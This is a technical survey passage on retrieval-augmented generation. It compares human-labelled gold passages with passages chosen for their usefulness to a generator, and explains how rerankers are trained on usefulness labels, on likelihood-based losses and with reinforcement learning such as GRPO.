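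Each question had two candidate pools: the top 20 passages from the BGE-M3 retriever, and the same 20 merged with the human-labelled gold passages. A passage counted as useful to a generator only if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. The generator then answered again with all its useful passages in one prompt. The table shows the results for Llama on Natural Questions.

| Passages in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
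|---|---|
| None | 36.24 |
| Top 20 | 58.12 |
| Top 20 and human gold | 61.16 |
| Human gold | 70.46 |
| Useful ones from the top 20 | 76.17 |
| Useful ones from the merged pool | 80.30 |

Human-labelled gold passages did far better than the retriever's top 20, and adding those 20 to the gold passages lowered accuracy by more than 9 points. The passages useful to Llama beat the gold passages by 9.8 points, with an average of 1.9 passages per question instead of 3. For the three Qwen models, the passages useful to each model beat the gold passages by 8.6 to 11.3 points.

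### What the generator receives when no passage helps

No passage counts as useful for a question that the generator already answers correctly. This applies to at least 36% of Llama's questions on Natural Questions and at least 75% on TriviaQA.

When a question's set of useful passages is empty, the generator evidently answers without passages. The prompt for these questions includes an instruction to rely on "internal knowledge", and the accuracy figures are consistent with this. Llama scored 97.01% on TriviaQA with its useful passages, which would be impossible if questions with empty sets counted as failures. The generator also does not seem to fall back on the retrieved passages, since Qwen3-8B scored 74.60% with the passages chosen for Llama, well below the 87.61% it reached with the top 20 retrieved passages.

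The comparison therefore gives the model-specific passages an advantage unrelated to their content. Every question that Llama can already answer stays correct, because the prompt is unchanged and a temperature of 0 removes random variation. With human gold passages in the prompt, Llama answered 92.22% of those questions correctly. These are 36.24% of all questions, so the 7.78% loss lowers overall accuracy by 2.8 points.

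These 2.8 points are more than a quarter of Llama's 9.8-point lead on Natural Questions. The other 7.0 points come from questions that Llama could not answer without passages, where it did better with its useful passages than with human-labelled passages. Across the four generators and three datasets, using no passages for questions the generator can already answer accounts for 19% to 44% of the lead. The share is largest for Llama on TriviaQA, where the generator needs passages least.

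Zhang, Bi and colleagues attribute the errors on already answerable questions to over-reliance, where a generator follows the passages even when its own knowledge is sufficient. This is plausible, but their definition of these questions exaggerates the effect. The generator got all of them right without passages, sometimes by a lucky guess, so any change to the prompt can lower the score but not raise it.

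### Smaller margins on MS MARCO

On MS MARCO, useful passages from the merged pool beat human-labelled passages by 4.8 to 7.3 points. But a working system can choose only from the passages its retriever found, and with that restriction the lead nearly disappears. In the next table, the fourth column shows the gain from using no passages for questions the generator can already answer, and the last column shows the lead without that gain.

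| Generator | Human gold (%) | Useful ones from the top 20 (%) | Gain from using no passages | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 60.33 | 62.96 | 2.44 | +0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.86 | 66.71 | 2.38 | −0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.37 | 70.58 | 1.72 | −1.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.65 | 70.02 | 1.22 | −1.85 |

For questions the generators could not answer alone, human gold passages thus served about as well as the best of 20 retrieved passages, or slightly better. For Natural Questions, the same calculation still puts the model-specific passages 2.0 to 5.1 points ahead.

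The origin of the labels probably explains much of the contrast. MS MARCO's editors wrote each answer from the passages they marked, so a gold passage is likely to contain the reference answer in nearly the same words. Another passage may give a different but acceptable figure or name, which string matching rejects, and this favours the gold passages. The comparison also partly tests the retriever, because the top 20 may not include the gold passage.

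### Human passages that don't help, and useful ones that people never marked

Zhang, Bi and colleagues report that only about half of the human gold passages on Natural Questions and MS MARCO count as useful, but the share depends heavily on which questions one includes. On MS MARCO, a question has 1.05 human gold passages on average, of which 0.45 (43%) are useful to Llama. But only about 48% of the questions have any passage that is useful to Llama. If the gold passages are spread evenly across questions, each of those questions has 0.93 useful gold passages on average, or nearly 90% of its gold passages. On Natural Questions, the same calculation raises the share from 22% to about 50%.

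Most of the missing overlap on MS MARCO therefore comes from questions that Llama could already answer or that no passage helped it answer. On Natural Questions, many gold passages didn't help even when another passage did.

One clue to these failures is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

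Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, and a model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. For questions where a generator had at least one useful passage, Zhang, Bi and colleagues compared the gold passages that were useful with those that weren't. The useful ones had lower perplexity, most clearly on Natural Questions and less clearly on MS MARCO. When they measured the question and passage together, useful pairs had lower perplexity on all three datasets. Within the Qwen family, the models that answered better also had lower perplexity on the gold passages.

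They suggest that generators have trouble reading the high-perplexity passages. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and other explanations fit it. For example, a passage that clearly answers a question shares names and phrases with it, which makes the pair more predictable even if the passage is no easier to read. Rewriting the unhelpful gold passages in plainer language, without changing their facts, could separate these two explanations.

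Conversely, about two thirds of the passages useful to Llama on Natural Questions (1.9 per question) are not human-labelled gold. After examining cases, Zhang, Bi and colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of the passages in a generator's useful set are useful for the question in general, not just to that generator. Annotators would probably have marked many of them if they had seen them. So to the extent that retrieved passages add to the lead, they largely make up for incomplete labels, and more thorough human annotation could provide much of the same gain.

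### Swapping passages between models

If usefulness depends on the generator, passages chosen for one model should help another model less. To test this, Zhang, Bi and colleagues gave each generator the passages chosen as useful for each of the others. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with passages from the merged pool.

| Generator | Its own passages (%) | Human gold (%) | Llama 8B's (%) | Qwen 8B's (%) | Qwen 14B's (%) | Qwen 32B's (%) |
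|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 80.30 | 70.46 | – | 69.02 | 68.45 | 67.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.60 | 67.32 | 57.95 | – | 64.01 | 61.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.68 | 71.55 | 64.26 | 70.11 | – | 68.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.16 | 73.60 | 66.58 | 71.91 | 72.47 | – |

Every generator did best with passages chosen for it, second best with human-labelled passages, and worst with passages chosen for another model. The researchers conclude that passages chosen for one model don't transfer to others, while human-labelled passages work reasonably well for all models, though they aren't ideal for any one. They also see a similarity within model families, since the Qwen models did better with one another's passages than with Llama's.

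Empty sets offer a simpler explanation for much of this. When Llama can already answer a question without passages, its set for that question is empty, so any other model given Llama's set must also answer without passages, whether or not it can. The effect is easy to see on TriviaQA. The second column estimates the share of questions that come with at least one passage, calculated as the first model's accuracy with its own passages minus its accuracy without any. This assumes that a generator with useful passages almost always answers correctly.

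| Passages chosen for | Questions with a passage (%) | Llama 8B's accuracy (%) | Qwen 8B's accuracy (%) | Qwen 14B's accuracy (%) | Qwen 32B's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21 | 97.01 | 74.60 | 83.13 | 85.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 88.71 | 78.99 | 87.50 | 97.18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29 | 90.05 | 81.77 | 97.20 | 90.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 91.14 | 95.84 | 91.38 | 91.58 |
| Human gold | – | 90.67 | 88.04 | 91.25 | 91.42 |

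Leaving out each model's result with its own passages, accuracy in every column rises with the share of questions that have a passage. Qwen3-8B answers the fewest questions without passages, so its sets are empty least often, and its passages help the other three models slightly more than the human-labelled ones do. Llama answers the most questions without passages, and its passages help other models least. These differences in how many questions have a passage could also explain much of the apparent resemblance between models of the same family.

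One model's useful passages seem to transfer fairly well to another. On Natural Questions, Llama's passages cover about 44% of the questions, yet they raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 24.71% to 57.95%, a gain of 33 points. Only the covered questions can contribute to that gain, so Qwen3-8B must have answered at least roughly three quarters of them correctly. The generators differ mainly in which facts they lack. A cleaner test of swapping passages between models would use only questions that neither model can answer unaided. For a company's private files, which no generator has seen in training, one model's useful passages should transfer considerably better than these figures suggest.

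### How close can a real selector come?

Zhang, Bi and colleagues describe the accuracies with useful passages as an upper bound on what selection could achieve, because the procedure uses the reference answer to choose passages. It also gives the generator more than 20 attempts at each question, so some of the chosen passages will have turned a wrong answer into a correct one by luck. The bound is not strict, since two passages that fail separately could lead to a correct answer together, but this should be uncommon for single-hop questions.

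The same researchers measured how much of the possible gain a generator can get by itself. Each one wrote a draft answer from the top 20 passages, then named the passages that were useful to it, and finally answered from those. The results for Natural Questions are:

| Generator | All top 20 (%) | Its own selection (%) | Selection using the reference answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 58.12 | 59.0 | 76.17 |
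| Qwen3-8B | 58.41 | 58.6 | 74.59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.73 | 61.4 | 76.84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.08 | 63.5 | 78.39 |

Llama gained about 1 of a possible 18 points, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse than with no selection.

The generators were especially bad at rejecting every passage, even though the prompt told them to select a passage only if its information was new to them. When a question from the Natural Questions dataset had no useful passage, they returned an empty selection less than 2% of the time. Judging passages one at a time made them reject more passages, including some they needed. On the multi-step questions of 2WikiQA, this method raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions it could already answer from 76.5% to 86.3%, but lowered its accuracy on the others from 31.0% to 17.3%.

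### Why a stronger model's selection works better

The result of the first swap test reversed when the generators exchanged these real selections. The table gives the average accuracy over six datasets: the three above plus HotpotQA, 2WikiQA and FEVER, which is a set of claims to verify.

| Generator | Llama 8B selects (%) | Qwen 8B selects (%) | Qwen 14B selects (%) | Qwen 32B selects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
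| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.1 | 60.2 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5 | 60.3 | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.2 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

On average, every generator did best with passages selected by the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Llama gained 1.7 points by using that model's selections instead of its own, even though the two models belong to different families. The smaller Qwen models gained less than half a point, and on Natural Questions Qwen3-8B still did best with its own selections. The largest improvement was Llama's on 2WikiQA, from 36.4% to 41.3%, so a strong selector may matter most when the evidence is spread over several passages.

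The results of the two swap tests are compatible because the selections contain different information. A selection based on measured accuracy shows exactly which questions a generator can't answer alone, which is of little use to another generator. A selection based on a model's own judgement contains almost none of this information, since the model selects something for nearly every question. Its quality depends instead on how well the model recognises evidence, an ability that is useful to any generator and that larger models usually have more of. A larger model's draft answer is also more likely to be right, so it is a better guide to which passages matter.

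*Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that retrieval models trained on a language model's annotations led to better answers than models trained only on human labels or only on scores from the question-answering task. If a strong model's judgements suit most generators, developers could keep the same labels when they replace the generator. Labels based on measured accuracy would need new runs each time, because they partly depend on which facts the generator already knows.

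## How can a reranker be trained on usefulness labels taken from a model?

A developer first has a language model score how useful the candidate passages are for many training questions. The developer then turns these scores into targets, such as a probability for each passage or a preferred order, and fits the reranker to them. Because the labels are now fixed, this step resembles ordinary training on relevance labels. The finished reranker needs no reference answers or extra runs of the generator.

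### From answer likelihoods to a loss

The best-known loss of this kind uses answer likelihood, the probability $\ell_i$ that a generator gives to the reference answer after reading passage $i$. Suppose each of the $n$ candidates is equally likely beforehand to be the source of the answer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that passage $i$ is the source, given the answer:

$$Q_i=\frac{\ell_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j}$$

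This is the target. The reranker's scores $s_i$ define a second distribution over the same passages:

$$R_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $R$ is from $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R)=\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{R_i}=\sum_i Q_i\log Q_i-\sum_i Q_i\log R_i$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the reranker, so training can only reduce the second term, which is the InfoNCE loss with $Q_i$ in place of the human label $y_i$. Because the targets add up to one, this term equals $\log\sum_j e^{s_j}-\sum_i Q_i s_i$, and its derivative with respect to $s_i$ is $R_i-Q_i$. Training therefore raises a passage's score when its share $R_i$ is below the target $Q_i$ and lowers it when the share is above the target.

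Take the tablespoon question again, with the answer "16" and a reranker that wrongly puts a guide to measuring spoons first:

| Passage | Likelihood $\ell$ | Target $Q$ | Score $s$ | Share $R$ | $Q\log(Q/R)$ | $R-Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion table | 0.90 | 0.783 | 1 | 0.260 | 0.864 | −0.523 |
| Guide to spoons | 0.20 | 0.174 | 2 | 0.705 | −0.244 | 0.531 |
| Recipe with 8 tablespoons | 0.05 | 0.043 | −1 | 0.035 | 0.009 | −0.008 |

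The loss is 0.864 − 0.244 + 0.009 = 0.63. If training could move the scores directly, one gradient step of size 1 would change them to 1.52, 1.47 and −0.99. The conversion table would then rank first, and the loss would fall to 0.19.

The targets depend only on the ratios between the likelihoods. If the generator can answer without the passages and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 with each of them, all the targets are equal. The reranker then learns to score the passages alike, even if only one of them contains the answer. Likelihoods of 0.001 and 0.00001 produce targets of 0.99 and 0.01, although neither passage would lead the generator to the right answer.

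### Atlas and REPLUG

Researchers first used these signals to train retrievers. In Atlas, Izacard and colleagues trained a retriever together with a language model, without human relevance labels. They called the loss above perplexity distillation and compared it with three alternatives. Two keep the divergence but build the target from attention weights or leave-one-out scores. The third, EMDR², maximises $\log\sum_i R_i\,\ell_i$. In the tablespoon example, that sum is 0.38 and would reach its maximum of 0.90 if the conversion table had the whole share, whereas perplexity distillation would still leave the guide 17%.

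They found no consistent difference in quality between the four signals and chose perplexity distillation because it was stable and needed little compute. Training the retriever mattered more than the choice of signal. When they fine-tuned Atlas on 1,024 examples, exact match on Natural Questions was 38.0 with a fixed retriever and 47.0 with one that was trained further. But the initial retriever was trained without relevance labels, so this result can't show whether the language model's signal is better than human labels.

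In REPLUG, Shi and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only the retriever. They used 800,000 stretches of text, with the first half of each as the query and the second half standing in for the answer. For each query, the retriever fetched 20 documents and the GPT-3 model Curie scored them. Training ran for 25,000 steps of 64 queries each, for a total of 32 million query–document pairs. They had to rebuild the search index every 3,000 steps because the stored document vectors went out of date as the retriever changed. A reranker has no such index, so it is simpler to train this way.

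REPLUG's loss differs from the one above in two ways. Its target applies a softmax to the likelihoods themselves:

$$Q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\beta}},\qquad \beta=0.1$$

This would give the conversion table a target of 0.999 instead of 0.78. But the second halves of the training texts were 128 tokens long, and the full probability of a text that long is close to zero regardless of the document. The formula would then make all the targets nearly equal, so the implementation presumably adjusts for length.

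REPLUG also reverses the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,Q)$, which penalizes the model being trained less for overlooking a useful passage. If two passages are equally useful and that model gives them shares of 99% and 1%, the loss is 0.64 in REPLUG's direction and 1.61 in the other.

Shi and colleagues tested the retriever with Codex, a larger OpenAI model, on two question sets and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions:

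| System | Natural Questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex without retrieval | 40.6 | 73.6 | 68.3 |
| With the original retriever | 44.7 | 76.8 | 71.4 |
| With the retriever trained on likelihoods | 45.5 | 77.3 | 71.8 |

Most of the gain came from adding retrieval. Training the retriever added another 0.4 to 0.8 points, even though the training signal came from Curie on ordinary text and this improvement was measured with a different generator on a different task.

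*Unveiling the Magic* (2024) proposes indicators of whether attention distillation is helping, but these indicators did not hold for an Atlas model that used perplexity distillation.

### LURE-RAG and UR-RAG

*LURE-RAG* (Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis, 2026) applies the idea to rerankers. For each question, BM25 or a dense retriever supplies ten passages, and the reranker picks five for the generator. To create the labels, Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, answers each training question with one passage at a time. A passage's utility is the score of the resulting answer under a measure such as F1, essentially an eRAG score.

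LURE-RAG's reranker is deliberately small. It uses LambdaMART, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and it sees only 14 numbers for each question–passage pair:

- Five describe the question: its length, its number of distinct words, and the lowest, highest and average rarity of its words.
- Five give the same statistics for the passage.
- One counts the words that the two share, and one is the retriever's score.
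- Two measure how far the question and passage share topics, according to a statistical topic model.

LambdaMART compares passages in pairs. If passage $i$ has a higher utility than passage $j$, it adjusts their scores with a force of

$$\lambda_{ij}=-\frac{\Delta\text{nDCG}_{ij}}{1+e^{\,s_i-s_j}}$$

where $\Delta\text{nDCG}_{ij}$ is the size of the change in nDCG if the two passages swapped places. (The full formula has a scale parameter, set to 1 here.) Suppose the conversion table has utility 1, the guide and recipe have utility 0, and the scores are again 1, 2 and −1. Swapping the table with the guide above it would raise nDCG from 0.63 to 1, which gives a force of 0.73 × 0.37 = 0.27. Swapping it with the recipe below would lower nDCG to 0.50, for a force of only 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016. LURE-RAG therefore still optimises nDCG, but with utilities in place of relevance grades.

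A second version, UR-RAG, replaces the trees with SBERT, a small neural text encoder, and trains it with this loss:

$$L=\sum_{u_i>u_j}\Big(\frac{1}{r_i}-\frac{1}{r_j}\Big)\log\big(1+e^{\,s_j-s_i}\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is a passage's utility and $r_i$ is its rank by utility. The pair at ranks 1 and 10 has a weight of 0.9, and the pair at ranks 9 and 10 has 0.011, so mistakes about the best passages count most.

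Chandra and colleagues also trained the same encoder with REPLUG's divergence loss. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA (TQA) with BM25 candidates. An answer counts as correct if it contains a reference answer.

| Passages in the prompt | NQ, Llama 1B (%) | NQ, Phi-3 3.8B (%) | NQ, Qwen 14B (%) | TQA, Llama 1B (%) | TQA, Phi-3 3.8B (%) | TQA, Qwen 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
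| None | 12.2 | 19.7 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| BM25's top five | 28.8 | 26.8 | 35.5 | 28.4 | 34.9 | 39.8 |
| LURE-RAG | 28.9 | 28.2 | 37.1 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 40.6 |
| Encoder with divergence loss | 29.3 | 29.0 | 37.8 | 30.3 | 36.0 | 41.1 |
| UR-RAG | 30.0 | 29.3 | 38.2 | 31.1 | 36.8 | 41.9 |

UR-RAG scored highest throughout, 1.2 to 2.7 points above BM25's order and 0.4 to 0.8 points above the divergence loss. It also scored highest with candidates from the dense retriever. Chandra and colleagues conclude that training on utility beats relevance-based ranking, but none of their baselines is a reranker trained on relevance labels. The gain over BM25 may come largely from adding a trained reranker of any kind.

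The LURE-RAG paper emphasises that its reranker reaches 97–98% of the accuracy of the encoder trained with the divergence loss. This overstates the reranker's contribution, because BM25's order with no reranker already reaches 92–98%. LURE-RAG achieves about 60–72% of the encoder's improvement over BM25 in five of the six columns of results, and 27% in the other. BM25's score was by far the most important of LURE-RAG's 14 inputs, and removing the topic features changed accuracy by at most half a point. From these inputs, LURE-RAG can learn that useful passages tend to have certain lengths or rare words, but it can't check whether a passage states the answer.

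### Training on passages that change the answer

*Understand What LLM Needs* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes DPA-RAG, a method that learns mainly from passages that change whether an answer is correct. For each training question, the generator answers once without passages and once with each of the passages the retriever ranked 1st, 25th, 50th and 100th. A passage is a positive example if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a negative example if it does the reverse. Only about 20% of the training questions have a passage of either kind. To enlarge this set, GPT-3.5 writes variants of the questions, and a second model removes those that contradict the original.

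Dong and colleagues then fine-tune a BGE reranker with a weighted sum of three losses. One is binary cross-entropy on the positive and negative examples. Positives come only from questions that the generator answers incorrectly without passages, and negatives only from questions that it answers correctly without them. The reranker could therefore reduce this loss by learning to distinguish the two kinds of question, without comparing passages.

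The other losses make up for this. The pairwise loss is $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$ for a preferred passage $w$ and a less preferred passage $l$. The loss is 1.31 if $w$ scores 1 and $l$ scores 2, and 0.31 if the scores are swapped. The preferred order comes from a weighted average of the generator's preference score and the retriever's similarity score, so it still depends partly on relevance. The contrastive loss moves a question's representation closer to its helpful passages and away from passages that belong to other questions.

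With Llama 2 7B as the generator, DPA-RAG raised accuracy from 50.9% to 56.0% on Natural Questions and from 63.9% to 70.2% on TriviaQA. These gains also include the effect of fine-tuning the generator. Removing the trained reranker lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on Natural Questions and 3.6 on TriviaQA. Part of that loss may come from having no reranker at all, if the passages were left in the retriever's order. In a separate comparison, however, an unmodified BGE reranker added only 1.5 points on Natural Questions and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on TriviaQA. The usefulness labels therefore probably helped, at least on TriviaQA.

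### Human labels and model judgements on the same questions

The methods so far need reference answers to create labels, but a developer can instead ask a strong language model which passages are useful. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human ones on about 491,000 MS MARCO questions in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, an earlier version of their annotation study. They trained retrievers instead of rerankers. Every method labelled the same passages: the human-labelled passage for each question and a set of hard negatives.

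The annotator, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, first picks the relevant passages. It then drafts an answer from them and either selects the useful passages or ranks them by usefulness. It selected 6.2 passages per question as relevant and 2.9 as useful. Keeping only the top 10% of the usefulness ranking left about one passage per question, and 71% of these passages were the human-labelled ones.

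Extra positives can hurt training if some of them are wrong. Suppose a question has two positives, with softmax shares of 0.6 and 0.1. A loss that treats them separately is $-\log 0.6-\log 0.1=2.81$, and most of it comes from the second passage, which may be mislabelled. Zhang, Tang and colleagues instead add the shares before taking the logarithm, which gives $-\log 0.7=0.36$. This loss is low as long as the retriever ranks either passage highly.

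They tested each retriever on MS MARCO and on two datasets not used to train it. For MRR@10, each question scores 1 divided by the position of the first labelled passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and the scores are averaged over all questions. Llama 3.1-8B wrote the answers.

| Training labels | MRR@10, MS MARCO | Answer ROUGE-L, MS MARCO | Exact match, Natural Questions | Exact match, HotpotQA |
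|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 38.6 | 35.7 | 42.8 | 31.5 |
| Answer likelihood, as in REPLUG | 33.8 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| Selected as useful | 35.3 | 34.7 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| Top of usefulness ranking | 35.7 | 35.1 | 45.4 | 31.4 |
| Top of usefulness ranking, then human | 39.2 | 35.9 | 43.8 | 31.4 |

Human labels gave better results than the model's labels on MS MARCO, where the reference answers come from the human-labelled passages. But on a small test set that GPT-4o mini relabelled by usefulness, the retriever trained on usefulness selections performed better. On Natural Questions, training on labels from the top of the usefulness ranking gave an exact match score 2.6 points higher than training on human labels. The differences on HotpotQA were not significant.

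The comparison between human labels and the top of the usefulness ranking is unusually well controlled, because both use the same questions, candidates and loss, with about one positive per question. But it doesn't establish that usefulness is the better criterion, because the model may simply have corrected errors in MS MARCO's sparse labels. Having the same annotator label both relevance and usefulness would help to separate the two explanations. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained one retriever on the passages that Qwen selected as relevant and another on those it selected as useful, which reached MRR@10 scores of 33.5 and 35.3 respectively. However, the relevance labels had twice as many positives, and the comparison did not include generated answers.

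Answer likelihood did worst on every measure in the table. Zhang, Tang and colleagues think it ties the retriever too closely to MS MARCO's answers.

The two kinds of label can also complement each other. Training on usefulness rankings first and then on a random 20% of the human labels brought MRR@10 to 38.3, close to the result with all the human labels, and exact match on Natural Questions to 44.7. The order of training matters, since with usefulness selections MRR@10 was 38.2 when the 20% came second but only 33.2 when it was mixed in from the start.

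### Distilling usefulness judgements into a small model

A large model is too slow to judge 100 passages for every user's question, but a smaller one can learn to copy its judgements, a process called distillation. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares two student models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, that learn from Qwen3-32B on the same 100,000 MS MARCO questions, with 20 BM25 passages per question. One student copies the teacher's relevance ranking, while the other copies the teacher's draft answer and selection of useful passages, and so also learns how many passages to keep.

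Each student reads 20 passages at a time. The ranking student starts at the bottom of the list and moves the best passages upward. The selector starts at the top, because its draft answer depends on good evidence, and carries up to ten selected passages into the next window. The table compares the selector's exact match with the ranking student's at its best cutoff between 5 and 100 passages.

| Retriever and generator | HotpotQA, ranking | HotpotQA, selection | Natural Questions, ranking | Natural Questions, selection |
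|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama 3.1-8B | 37.8 | 39.0 | 45.3 | 45.1 |
| BGE, Llama 3.1-8B | 38.4 | 41.6 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| BM25, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 44.6 |
| BGE, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5 | 43.6 | 48.1 | 48.1 |

Selection was significantly better on HotpotQA, by 1.0 to 3.2 points, but not on Natural Questions. Shorter prompts may explain part of the HotpotQA advantage. Each HotpotQA question has two gold passages, and with BGE the selector had 64% recall and 58% precision. These figures imply that it kept about 2.2 passages per question. The smallest cutoff for the ranking student was five, and Llama's answers improved steadily as the cutoff fell from 100 to five, so a cutoff of two or three might have narrowed the gap. But Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy hardly changed between cutoffs of five and 40, so shorter prompts are a less convincing explanation for its gains.

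The student doesn't match its teacher, but distillation closed about 62% of the gap on HotpotQA with BM25 candidates. Llama's exact match was 33.1 with the 1.7-billion-parameter student's selections before distillation, 39.0 with its selections after distillation, and 42.6 with the teacher's.

### What fixed labels miss

Most of these labels rate each passage on its own, a limitation that Chandra and colleagues and Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge. When passages help only in combination, as in the Marie Curie example, each has a utility of 0. LURE-RAG then has no pair to train on, and DPA-RAG discards the question. Two copies of a useful passage have the same target, so the reranker learns to place them side by side.

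Labels can also go out of date when the developer changes the generator. Suppose a new generator can do the tablespoon conversion without help from a passage, and gives "16" a probability of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 with the three passages. Fresh targets would be 0.35, 0.34 and 0.32, whereas the stored ones are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The old labels do little harm here because they rank the passages in the same order. They are more harmful if the new generator is misled by a distractor that did not mislead the old one. For example, labels from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model would not teach a reranker to withhold the false passage about "On the Road Again" from the 3-billion-parameter model.

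In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang and colleagues note that labels made for one generator may suit it better but transfer less well to others. LURE-RAG's results suggest that this drop in transfer can be modest. UR-RAG was trained on labels from Phi-3-mini, yet it improved Qwen 14B's accuracy about as much as Phi-3-mini's. One likely reason is that its training loss compares passages only within a question, so the effect of the generator already knowing the answer largely cancels out. But Chandra and colleagues did not train a separate reranker for each generator, so it is unknown how much labels from each generator would have helped.

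Errors in the stored labels also persist, so an irrelevant passage remains a positive example throughout training if the generator happened to guess the right answer when given it. The labels also cover only one retriever's candidates, and a new retriever may return different distractors. Atlas avoids some of these problems by recomputing its signal as the language model and retriever change. For a reranker with 100,000 training questions and 20 candidates per question, recomputing all the labels would take two million generator runs each time.

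## How does reinforcement learning train a reranker on answer quality?

Reinforcement learning replaces stored usefulness labels with trial and error. The reranker chooses some passages, the generator answers from them, and training makes that choice more likely if the answer was good. Because the generator reads the chosen passages together, the feedback covers combinations that single-passage labels miss. The feedback is also always about passages that the current reranker would choose.

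### Policy, reward, baseline and advantage

Reinforcement learning treats the reranker as a policy, which assigns a probability to each available choice. A softmax turns the reranker's scores into probabilities, and the training program samples passages according to them, so it sometimes selects passages that the reranker ranks low. A reward is a number that rates the outcome, such as the exact-match score of the generated answer, and training aims to maximize the expected reward.

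The answer changes in jumps as passages enter or leave the prompt, so a program cannot follow the slope of the reward directly. It can use an identity instead. If $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability of choice $a$, $r$ is the reward it leads to, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the reranker's parameters $\theta$, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

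A program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling choices and recording their rewards, without access to the generator's internals. Here $b$ is the baseline, and $r-b$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Any baseline works as long as it does not depend on the choice being judged, because the probabilities add up to one and the term with $b$ therefore averages to zero.

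Suppose the reranker from the tablespoon example assigns a probability of 0.26 to the conversion table, 0.70 to the guide to spoons and 0.04 to the recipe. The generator receives one passage, and the reward is 1 if that passage is the table and 0 otherwise. The expected reward, 0.26, is a natural baseline.

| Baseline | Change to the table's score when the table is drawn | Change when another passage is drawn | Average change |
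|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The average is the same, but the individual updates vary less with the baseline, so training needs fewer samples.

If the reranker selects one of 100 candidates, a developer could have the generator answer from each candidate separately and calculate the expected reward exactly. If it selects three, there are 970,200 possible ordered selections, so sampling is the only practical option.

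### Reinforcement learning with relevance as the reward

Reinforcement learning maximises whatever reward the developer defines, and several rerankers use it with relevance labels. For Rank-R1, Zhuang and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and takes the group's average reward as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

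If two of eight outputs pick the labelled passage, the average reward is 0.25. Those two outputs get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six get −0.58.

Zhuang and colleagues compared this with ordinary supervised training on the same kind of MS MARCO label. The table gives nDCG@10 on the TREC 2019 queries and on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries require reasoning.

| Model size | TREC 2019, supervised | TREC 2019, reinforcement | BRIGHT, supervised | BRIGHT, reinforcement |
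|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.101 | 0.108 |
| 7B | 0.733 | 0.739 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 14B | 0.735 | 0.719 | 0.167 | 0.205 |

Reinforcement learning was clearly ahead only for the largest model on BRIGHT. Much of that lead came from the reasoning Rank-R1 writes before picking a passage, since the 14B model already scored 0.193 with the same prompt and no training. At first, reinforcement learning needed fewer training queries to reach a given score, but this advantage disappeared after about 5–7% of the data.

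*ERank* applies GRPO to a model that has already learned to score passages from 0 to 10. For each query, the model scores 20 passages five times each, and the training program ranks all 100 scores together. A score for a labelled passage earns $1/\text{rank}$, so first place earns 1 and fourth place 0.25. A score that puts an unlabelled passage above a labelled one is penalized. This reinforcement learning stage raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks from 32.8 to 33.8. Rewarding the model for matching a teacher model's scores instead lowered the average to 31.1, which suggests that the choice of reward mattered more than the use of reinforcement learning.

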